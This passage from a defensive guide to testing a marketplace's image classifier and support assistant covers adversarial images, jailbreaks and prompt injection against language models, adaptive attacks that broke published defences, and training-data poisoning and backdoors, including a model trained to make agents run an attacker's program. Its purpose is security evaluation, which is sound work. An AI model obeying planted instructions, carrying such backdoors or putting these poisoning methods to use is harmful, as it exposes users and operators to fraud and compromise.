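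Part of the explanation may lie outside the recognition model. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign stored. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while a fake sign only has to be detected once.

If *f*ⱼ is the success rate in stretch *j* of the approach, the chances for the whole system are roughly

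hiding = ∏ *f*ⱼ  and  appearing = 1 − ∏(1 − *f*ⱼ)

If an attack has a 50% success rate in each of five stretches, it hides a real sign about 3% of the time or makes a fake one appear about 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied this calculation to the three hiding attacks with full access to the model. Their average success per video frame was 47.5% to 87.1%, but their calculated success against the whole system was 5.2% for the weakest attack and 45.1% for the strongest.

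The formulas treat the stretches as independent, which probably makes hiding a sign look harder than it is, since a sticker that works at 20 metres is likely to work at 19. Memory also can't explain why the attacks failed on the fourth car, which had no memory and still recognised every sign. And with only three runs, a sticker that worked half the time would still fail all three one time in eight. The study is good evidence that success rates on academic models don't carry over to cars in general, but weaker evidence that any particular car is safe.

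A seller who sticks a printed pattern on a knife has an easier task than someone attacking a car's vision system, because the seller chooses the light and the angle and needs only one photograph to get through. If each photograph had a 10% chance and the tries were independent, 20 tries would give an 88% chance of at least one success. Limiting retries would help the marketplace, as would checking all the photographs in a listing together.

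### Images shown to multimodal models and agents

A multimodal language model takes images as well as text, usually by converting each image into lists of numbers that it processes along with the words. An attacker who has the model's parameters can use PGD to adjust an image's pixels until the model is likely to reply with a chosen sentence. This can be easier than finding a text prompt with the same effect, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. Researchers have used such images to get past models' restrictions and to make models describe pictures wrongly. The attacks work best on models whose parameters are public and transfer much less reliably to closed commercial models.

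The consequences are greater for an agent that works from screenshots. An attacker may only need to place an altered picture, such as an advertisement, on a page the agent will visit, and the agent may respond with a click or a purchase. Testers should therefore count harmful actions as well as wrong descriptions. Readable instructions inside a picture are a form of prompt injection. If the marketplace's support model accepts photographs of damaged goods, it needs its own image test.

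### Adversarial training and randomised smoothing

*Adversarial training* puts attacked images into the training process. For parameters θ, it looks for

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*) ]

Adversarial training uses an attack, normally PGD, to produce images, then trains the model on them in the ordinary way. If the attack takes ten steps, each round of training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. Adversarial training can also make membership inference easier.

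Adversarial training doesn't protect against every kind of change. Croce and colleagues found that an ordinary model classified 74.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly after heavy fog was added, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across all the types of image damage in the collection they used. An owner whose sellers take photographs in poor conditions should test for those conditions separately.

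*Randomised smoothing* offers a guarantee. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Let *p*₁ be a lower bound on the probability of that answer under the noise, and *p*₂ an upper bound on the probability of any other. The answer then can't change for any alteration smaller than the certified radius

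*R* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The radius is a straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With σ = 0.25, *p*₁ = 0.9 and *p*₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.32.

A distance of 0.32 is very small for a large image. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, it allows a change of about a fifth of one brightness step per value. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255 moves the image a distance of 12.2. More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities but makes the images harder to classify, so clean accuracy falls.

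Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the radius at 99.9% confidence is about 0.62. Using 100,000 copies only raises it to about 0.95. Smoothing suits cases where a mistake is very serious and a slow answer is acceptable, so it is a poor fit for a marketplace that checks every upload. Croce and colleagues generally keep randomised defences off their leaderboards because many only make gradient attacks harder, but they make an exception for methods with concrete guarantees.

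### A test protocol

1. Write down the threat model, including ε, the number of tries and what the seller gets back from each upload. Sellers don't need their changes to be invisible, so the test should include cropping, overlays and odd angles as well as small pixel changes.
2. Choose about 1,000 images that nobody used in training, with plenty from the forbidden classes. A success rate near 50% then has a margin of error of about three points either way.
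3. Measure clean accuracy, and compare it with an ordinary model of the same design.
4. Run PGD with several random starts, then the full AutoAttack. The owner has the parameters and should use them even if sellers don't, because this gives a better idea of the worst case.
5. Design an adaptive attack on the whole system, including any resizing, compression or filter that comes before the model.
6. Attack through the real upload page, by transfer and by queries, and record the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 tries.
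7. If sellers could alter the object itself, print the patterns and photograph them. Repeat each set-up far more than three times.
8. Have people look at the successful images. If a knife is no longer recognisable as a knife, the classifier hasn't made a mistake.

Steps 4 and 6 give the map two separate ratings, one for an attacker with the parameters and one for an ordinary seller.

Some results suggest that the attack failed for technical reasons and the model is weaker than it looks:

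- Accuracy stays above zero when ε is 1. At that size the attacker can replace the whole picture, so a working white-box attack should always succeed.
- One step does more damage than many steps, or a black-box attack beats a white-box one. Either usually means that the gradients are misleading.
- Accuracy is still falling when the attack stops, so it needed more steps.
- Images transferred from an undefended version of the model do better than a direct attack, which points to a defence that hides the gradient.

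## Testing a language model for evasion

A tester of the marketplace's support assistant has to try both jailbreaks, where the attacker is the customer, and indirect prompt injections ("prompt injections" from here on), where the attacker is a third party such as a seller. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose wishes the attacker overrides: the designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection.

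Attacks by customers and attacks by sellers need separate tests because the attackers have different access. A customer sees each reply and can rephrase the attack. A seller who hides an instruction in a product description may never see a reply, but the attack runs again, without further effort, whenever a shopper asks about the product.

### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

Web developers dealt with a similar problem in databases by sending the command and the customer's data separately, so the database never treats a customer's name as a command. A language model takes in instructions and data together as one stream of text. Developers can put markers around the untrusted part and train the model to ignore instructions inside it. This makes the model less likely to follow a planted instruction, but can't rule it out.

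Attacks are harder to distinguish from legitimate instructions because the assistant should act on some of the text it retrieves. If a help page contains an instruction to ask for a photograph of the damage, the assistant should follow it. A rule to ignore every instruction in retrieved text would keep the assistant from doing its job.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that, for this reason, prompt injection may never be fully solved at the model level, according to SuperAlign. OpenAI admitted something similar in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

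### How the test differs from an image test

Someone testing an image model can limit each pixel change to ε and report accuracy within that limit. Text has no natural equivalent, since an attacker can rewrite the whole message. Someone testing a language model has to set other limits, such as on the number of tries, the length of the text and where the attacker can put it.

Searching for an attack is also harder, because the gradient methods that work on images adapt badly to words. Nasr and colleagues cite a well-known gradient attack that takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to find a 20-token suffix.

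The biggest difference from testing an image classifier is in scoring. A photograph of a knife has one correct label, but a reply can be harmful, harmless, or partly harmful and too vague to use. A person or another model has to judge it, and the choice of pass mark can change the result a great deal. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked testers to find a single method that would make a protected model answer eight forbidden questions about weapons. An answer counted if it earned at least half the marks of an unprotected model's answer. Against one system, the testers found 13 methods that got answers to more than five questions but only four that got answers to all eight, and the system's owner could truthfully report either number.

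Judges also make mistakes, which matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed. A judge that catches nine of them but wrongly counts 2% of the failures as successes will report about 29 successes, nearly three times the true number. An automated attacker may also learn to fool the judge instead of the model, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand. When the attacker wants the model to take an action, the tester can avoid the problem by checking the records, for example to see whether the payment system issued a refund.

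### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this is 63%. Independence means that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the chance that the next one succeeds, which is rarely true in practice.

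Published results for several versions of Anthropic's Claude can serve as a check. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the security firm Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's own results for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards.

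| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates every time, probably because *p* is an average over easy and hard scenarios. If half the scenarios have a 2% chance of being broken per attempt and the other half can't be broken, the average is 1%, but 100 attempts at each break only 43% of scenarios instead of the 63% given by the formula.

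Attackers who learn from refusals can succeed more often than the formula for independent tries predicts. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations averaging about five messages. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with single prompts to 24.7% in conversations, about twice what the formula gives for five tries. For Claude Opus 4.6 it rose from 3.6% to 16.2%, almost exactly what the formula gives. For Amazon's Nova Micro it fell from 64.9% to 30.9%, so the conversations can't simply have been the same attack with more tries. A single-prompt score therefore doesn't reliably predict whether the success rate will rise or fall in conversations, or by how much.

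Readers of these reports also need to check what the percentage counts. In one browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported a 1.4% success rate for Opus 4.5 with its improved safeguards. That is the share of attacks that worked, and the share of environments in which at least one attack worked could be much higher.

### What adaptive attacks did to twelve defences

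Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The team's automated attacks generated a text, scored the result, kept the best candidates and repeated the process. The team also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants.

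| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that mark off or repeat the trusted text, or add a protective instruction | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate model that filters inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90%, except PIGuard at 71% |
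| A hidden check for signs that the input has taken over the model | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of known attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. The defences were tuned to block those attacks or very similar ones.

On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the 500 human contestants collectively succeeded every time. The contestants' result doesn't show how often one dishonest customer would succeed. The automated attackers also had a large computing budget, and against the filters they could see the detector's confidence score, which the marketplace's customers would never see. The study shows that these defences can be broken, but it wasn't designed to measure the resources needed to break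 them. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence that a system will resist other attacks. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of the coding tool Claude Code. A firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against the tool's automatic safety check and recorded a success rate of 0.00%. The researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that particular set-up and succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time. His sample was small, but even a few successes show that the 0.00% result didn't cover attacks of his kind.

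Automated attackers have improved since the contest. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained by having it attack other models while they learned to resist. It succeeded in 84% of a set of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in only a small share. OpenAI does not share GPT-Red, so the marketplace would still have to rely on weaker tools and skilled people.

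### Classifiers around the model

The strongest evidence for filters comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the model's output as it appeared. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The system required 23% more computation and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

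Later testers beat this design by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its answer so that the output meant nothing without the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which checks the output together with the input. To reduce computation, they added a first check, a linear probe, which uses numbers the protected model has already computed while writing its reply. Only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, go on to the larger classifier.

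| System | Attempts by testers | Methods answering more than five of eight questions | Computing cost, first system = 100 | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

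The system in the first row is a newer version of the 2025 design, so it refuses less than 0.38%. The evidence for large cost savings is convincing. The gain in robustness is less certain, because one success in 198,000 attempts is statistically compatible with a true rate higher than the first system's. Nobody in the bounty programme found a method that got either of the last two systems to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the programme found such methods for the third system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

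These results are compatible with those of Nasr and colleagues. A determined expert can probably break any of these systems, but the good ones make it slow. Testers tried for more than 1,700 hours to break the final system and found only one serious method, which took 30 of those hours. These figures are useful for a threat map, which has to include an estimate of the effort an attack would take.

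### Results for 2026 models

In the Gray Swan test quoted by Schneier on Security, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports another Gray Swan result, also for 15 attempts, of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rates differ by seven points, so the tests evidently weren't the same, and Astra's 8.5% isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%. Relative to Sol, Opus 5 did better than Astra, with a tenth of Sol's rate compared with about a third for Astra, but this is a rough comparison.

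Attack success depends on the setting as well as the model. VentureBeat reports that attackers eventually broke Opus 4.6 in most of the graphical-interface tests but failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In browser tests without safeguards, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 3.70% for Opus 5 with extended thinking, down from 31.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that with safeguards, the rate was zero across 129 scenarios. With that sample size, the true rate could still be about 2%, even against the same attackers.

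OpenAI reports that in its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Cisco independently tested slightly older models and found attack success rates in conversations ranging from about 8% to 88%. Turning on reasoning mode cut the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.3% to 43.5%, so an owner has to test the exact configuration that customers will use.

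Making a model more robust does not necessarily make it refuse more harmless requests. In its own measurements, OpenAI found no increase in needless refusals after training on GPT-Red's attacks, and found that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors.

### The support assistant, with and without refunds

A tester should start with the actions and disclosures that would harm the marketplace, then try to cause each one through the customer's chat and through a seller's product description. Known attacks are useful for checking that an update hasn't reintroduced an old vulnerability. After running them, an automated attacker and a few skilled people should attack the complete system with full knowledge of its defences. The tester should report the share of scenarios broken within 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and the share of genuine requests refused.

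If the assistant can only write text and pass refund requests to a person, a customer gains little from a jailbreak, perhaps an embarrassing screenshot or a copy of the system prompt. The customer can gain more if the assistant can issue refunds itself. OpenAI tried GPT-Red on a live AI-run vending machine in its office, and Help Net Security reports that GPT-Red cut a price to $0.50, listed an expensive new item at the same price and cancelled another customer's order. This security exercise on a working system is enough to allow a rating above medium.

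Suppose a customer makes up to 100 tries, each taking 20 cents' worth of effort, and uses five accounts at €5 each, for a total cost of at most €45. A working method brings in ten refunds of €60 before the marketplace notices. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the tries are independent.

| Set-up | Chance per try | Chance within 100 tries | Expected gain | Gain ÷ cost | Rating |
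|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant issues refunds freely | 1% | 63% | €380 | 8.5 | High |
| Same powers, more robust model | 0.2% | 18% | €109 | 2.4 | Medium |
| Original model, but payment software caps refunds at €5 unless the courier has scanned the return | 1% | 63% | €32 | 0.7 | Low |

The cap protects more than the better model does because it limits how much a successful attacker can take. Blockchain News describes the same principle for human staff, who can issue refunds only up to limits set by fixed rules.

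Asking for confirmation works less well here. In OpenAI's deliberately confusing workplace tasks, a policy of asking the user before important actions reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Confirmation could protect a customer from a seller's hidden instruction, but a customer seeking an undeserved refund will simply confirm it.

Taking away the assistant's power to issue refunds doesn't deal with the seller either, because the seller can profit without the assistant handling any payment. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the assistant tell shoppers to pay outside the marketplace, and it works in 0.1% of the 5,000 chats in which the description appears, misleading five shoppers on average. If the seller takes €80 from each and spent €50 on the account and the listing, the ratio of takings to spending is 8.

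The marketplace could add a classifier, but it shouldn't expect a refusal rate as low as Anthropic's 0.05%. Questions about weapons are rare in ordinary conversation and fairly easy to recognise, whereas the assistant handles refund demands every day, and a dishonest one can be worded exactly like an honest one. If the assistant handles 20,000 chats a week, a 0.05% refusal rate would block 10 and a 1% rate would block 200. Many of those 200 would probably be from angry customers who were owed a refund.

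## Checking image and language training data for poisoning

Sellers and customers can also influence the next version of the image classifier and the support assistant if the marketplace trains on their photographs and chats. Outsiders may have some influence too, because both models probably start from a public or commercial model that was trained on data from the open web.

### What each type of poisoning leaves behind

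Availability poisoning makes a model less accurate overall, so an owner can usually detect it with standard accuracy measurements. The simplest method is *label flipping*, in which the attacker adds examples with wrong labels. Vassilev and colleagues note that these examples may need to make up a large share of the training data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, found that it was still unclear whether such attacks could seriously damage deep neural networks in practice.

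Targeted poisoning changes the answer for a few inputs the attacker chose in advance, such as one photograph of a banned knife. An attacker who controls the labels can add several similar photographs labelled "allowed". The marketplace's moderators assign the labels, so its sellers would need a clean-label attack. Zhu (2019) points out in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that these targeted attacks don't show up in a model's overall performance.

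A backdoor is more useful to the seller because one trigger works on every future listing. Clean-label backdoors also exist, but they usually need more poisoned examples. Fake ratings and clicks, planted retrieval documents and false fraud labels are poisoning too, but rankers and fraud scorers need their own tests.

### Targeted poisoning as a two-level problem

*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022) sets out clean-label targeted poisoning as one optimisation inside another:

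upper level: min over δ of *L*(*x*ₜ, *y*ₐ, θ(δ))

lower level: θ(δ) = the θ that minimises Σᵢ *L*(*x*ᵢ + δᵢ, *y*ᵢ, θ)

The lower level is the owner's ordinary training, which finds the parameters θ that best fit all the training images *x*ᵢ and their labels *y*ᵢ, including those the attacker has altered by δᵢ. At the upper level, the attacker chooses the alterations so that the trained model gives the wrong answer *y*ₐ ("allowed") for the target photograph *x*ₜ. No pixel value may change by more than a small limit ξ, and δᵢ is zero for every image the attacker doesn't control.

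Solving the problem directly is slow because the attacker would have to retrain the model to see the effect of each alteration. If training took ten hours and the search took 1,000 steps, the attack would take more than a year. *MetaPoison* (2020) approximates the retraining instead, and its attack worked on networks trained from scratch.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, avoided the lower level altogether. Their attacker starts from a harmless photograph *b* and looks for an image *p* that minimises

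‖*f*(*p*) − *f*(*x*ₜ)‖² + β‖*p* − *b*‖²

Here *f* gives the features, the numbers the network computes just before its final decision. The first term pulls the features of *p* towards those of the knife photograph, and the second keeps *p* looking like *b*. A moderator sees a harmless photograph and labels it "allowed". The classifier then learns to allow images with these features, including the knife photograph.

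The attack needed only one poisoned image when the owner reused an existing network and retrained just its last part, but about 50 when the owner trained the whole network. A marketplace that builds its classifier on a public image model is therefore more vulnerable, and the attacker can download the same model to calculate *f*.

### Backdoors in image models

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced backdoors in image classifiers. They were concerned about dishonest suppliers, since many companies pay someone else to train their models. They added a small patch to some training images, first of handwritten digits and then of US traffic signs, and relabelled those images as the class they wanted. The resulting networks did very well on the customer's own validation images, so an ordinary acceptance test would have passed them. Later researchers used physical objects such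 as sunglasses and earrings to trigger backdoors in face recognition models.

Contrastive image-text models are open to poisoning because they learn by matching each picture with its own caption, without a moderator checking the labels. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) attacked models trained on 3 million and 15 million captioned images from the internet. The poisoning did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy on clean images.

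### What a share of the web costs

Most early research assumed that an attacker could get examples into the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated how an attacker could do this. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different picture to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

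For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets in the study. For LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 40,800 images at 0.15 cents each. $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or 0.61% of FaceScrub, a much smaller and older set of faces. Older lists contain more expired domains, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it.

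Carlini and colleagues also tested whether a buyer who can't change the captions could do damage. In a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, about 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. With another 1,000 images, it made a safety filter flag a chosen harmless image as pornographic more than 90% of the time.

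Wikipedia is open to a different attack, which depends on timing. Its volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but many training sets use official copies of the site, which are made on a published schedule, with articles copied in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when an article would be copied. An attacker who edits the article just before then gets the text into the permanent copy, even if a volunteer soon removes it from the site. The researchers estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits to English articles would get through, and a median of 8.2% across other languages. Bans and limits on editing would probably stop anyone from doing this to a large part of the site.

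They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the expired-domain attack. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) show in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers can also plant text on public discussion pages, without needing to own or edit the site. Their method, HalfLife, estimates how much planted text survives crawling and filtering, which matters because an attacker may have to post many more documents than the model will learn from.

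### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to compromise a language model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget. The largest model therefore had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

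They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of data. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

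The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. In smaller experiments with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data.

The study is strong evidence that a bigger dataset does not automatically dilute poison, but weaker evidence about the attacks an owner would fear most. Gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in the language-switching experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. The largest model was also much smaller than today's leading ones. The team put the documents straight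 into the training set, so the figure of 250 does not include any extra documents an attacker would need to make up for those removed by filters.

### A fixed share and a fixed count

Suppose a developer's training set grows from 100 million documents to 1 billion, and the developer reads a random sample of 10,000 to look for poisoned ones.

| | 100 million documents | 1 billion documents |
|---|---|---|
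| If the attack needs 0.1% of the data: documents to plant | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Poisoned documents expected in the sample | 10 | 10 |
| If the attack needs 250 documents: their share of the data | 0.00025% | 0.000025% |
| Chance that the sample contains even one | 2.5% | 0.25% |

If an attack requires poisoning a fixed share of the training data, a tenfold larger dataset forces the attacker to plant ten times as many poisoned examples, and checking a sample of the same size works as well as before. If the attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned examples, the larger dataset adds no work for the attacker and makes checking that sample almost useless.

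Automatic filters have a similar problem. A filter that catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones would flag about 248 poisoned documents and a million innocent ones in the larger set. The developer could delete them all without losing much data, but there would be too many for people to read. An attacker who knew about the filter could plant 25,000 documents and expect 250 to get through.

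### What the 2026 studies add

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's program.

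The backdoor survived. When the trigger was a file path containing a chosen company's name, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test requests. The smaller models did so for 51.9% and 13.1%. A trigger made of rare characters, hidden in text supplied with the task, worked on the largest model for only 10.5% of requests. Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change, worked far better than sample conversations that showed the behaviour.

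Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison with the rare-character trigger. With 2,500 documents, the success rate fell to 1.4% of requests, even with 32 tries at each. These short documents contained about 500,000 tokens in total, close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. A similar amount of poison to that which reliably produced gibberish therefore rarely produced a harmful action in a finished agent. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run, and nobody ran the same test with the more effective file-path trigger. Because all three models were trained on the same amount of text, the study also doesn't test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the data grows.

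The evidence that poisoning takes a fixed number of examples is better for fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Fine-tuning sets are also small enough that a tiny share is only a few examples. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites an attack in which poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the rate of negative replies from 0% to 40%. If the marketplace fine-tuned its assistant on 10,000 chats, 0.1% would be ten chats.

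Preference data, in which people mark the better of two answers, seems harder to exploit. *GREAT* (2025) reports that earlier attacks succeeded by poisoning 1% to 5% of the data, a far larger share than 250 documents in a web-scale set. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs. One model then preferred the attacker's answer in 99.6% of the poisoned comparisons, up from 1.3%, but the preference carried over only partly to the answers it wrote itself. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds new pairs may need a large number of them. Most of these experiments report a percentage without varying the size of the dataset, so they can't show whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned pairs or on their number.

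Some developers replace human preferences with automatic scoring, such as checking whether code runs. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that this makes preference poisoning essentially impossible, because outsiders supply no preferences. But outsiders may still supply the training tasks, and *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small number of poisoned tasks was enough to plant a backdoor that switched off a model's refusals.

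### Six checks, in order

The checks that take the least effort come first, and each one reduces the work for the next. The marketplace can run all six on its own photographs and chats. For a base model, it has to ask the supplier about the first four.

Provenance records list where each batch of data came from, when, who could have changed it and who labelled it. They let the owner limit how much any one person contributes. If an attack takes 50 photographs and an account costs €20, a limit of 20 photographs per seller forces the attacker to open three accounts, for €60. A limit of two raises this to 25 accounts and €500. Waiting before using new data also helps. Carlini and colleagues estimated that holding Wikipedia's copies for a day to include moderators' corrections would catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% after five minutes. The owner can't detect poison from a trusted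 source with provenance records, but can use them to remove that source's data later.

**Hashes.** A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. Comparing hashes catches every picture that someone has replaced since the dataset's maintainer recorded its hash, but it also rejects many harmless files. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because websites resize and re-save pictures. "Perceptual" hashes tolerate such changes and would keep these images, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match one. Neither kind of hash helps if the file was already poisoned when the maintainer recorded its hash.

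**Deduplication** works against an attacker who posts one document thousands of times, but it does little against varied text. Hu and colleagues had a language model write their documents on thousands of topics in up to 50 styles. In a real incident at VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious software, somebody submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family. The owner should count the copies and their sources before deleting them, since a sudden burst of near-copies from new accounts is a warning sign.

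**Anomaly filters** look for examples that differ from the rest, either in the raw data or in the features a model computes from them. Vassilev and colleagues report that these filters work better when the attacker controls a fairly large part of the data, and that some failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. A text-quality filter would probably catch many of the gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used, but not the ordinary prose that Hu and colleagues used. In *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026), one scanner caught 70% of prompts with look-alike characters, but no scanner caught more than a few of those with an inserted trigger word.

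Vassilev and colleagues also describe a theoretical limit, which is that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without making assumptions about the attack. For example, if every photograph with a certain sticker is labelled "allowed", the sticker might be an attacker's trigger or the logo of a legitimate shop.

**Trigger searches** examine the trained model instead of the data. For image classifiers, a program looks for a small pattern that makes the model assign almost any picture to one class. This works best if the trigger always has the same shape and position.

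A language model has too many possible triggers to try one by one. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases. Scanners therefore look for indirect signs, and recent results depend heavily on the kind of trigger:

- *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner that examines only the parameters. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two small models. Against an attacker who knew how it worked, it found none in 16.
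- Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner lets the model write freely and relies on memorised poison appearing in the text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts had anything to do with it.
- BAIT looks for an output that the model is suspiciously ready to produce. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input, and BAIT did not detect it.

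Some detectors check each message while the model is in use. *LoRAScan* (2026), a detector for models customised with a small set of added parameters, blocked 98.5% of messages containing triggers from a public benchmark and let through 96.6% of clean ones. If the support assistant handled 20,000 chats a week with one check per chat, the detector would block about 680 clean ones. A clean scan is weak evidence of safety, but if a scanner identifies a specific phrase, the tester can try it.

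**Held-out behavioural tests.** The last check is to run the model on examples left out of training. Ordinary test questions catch availability poisoning but usually miss the other types. For example, Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3%.

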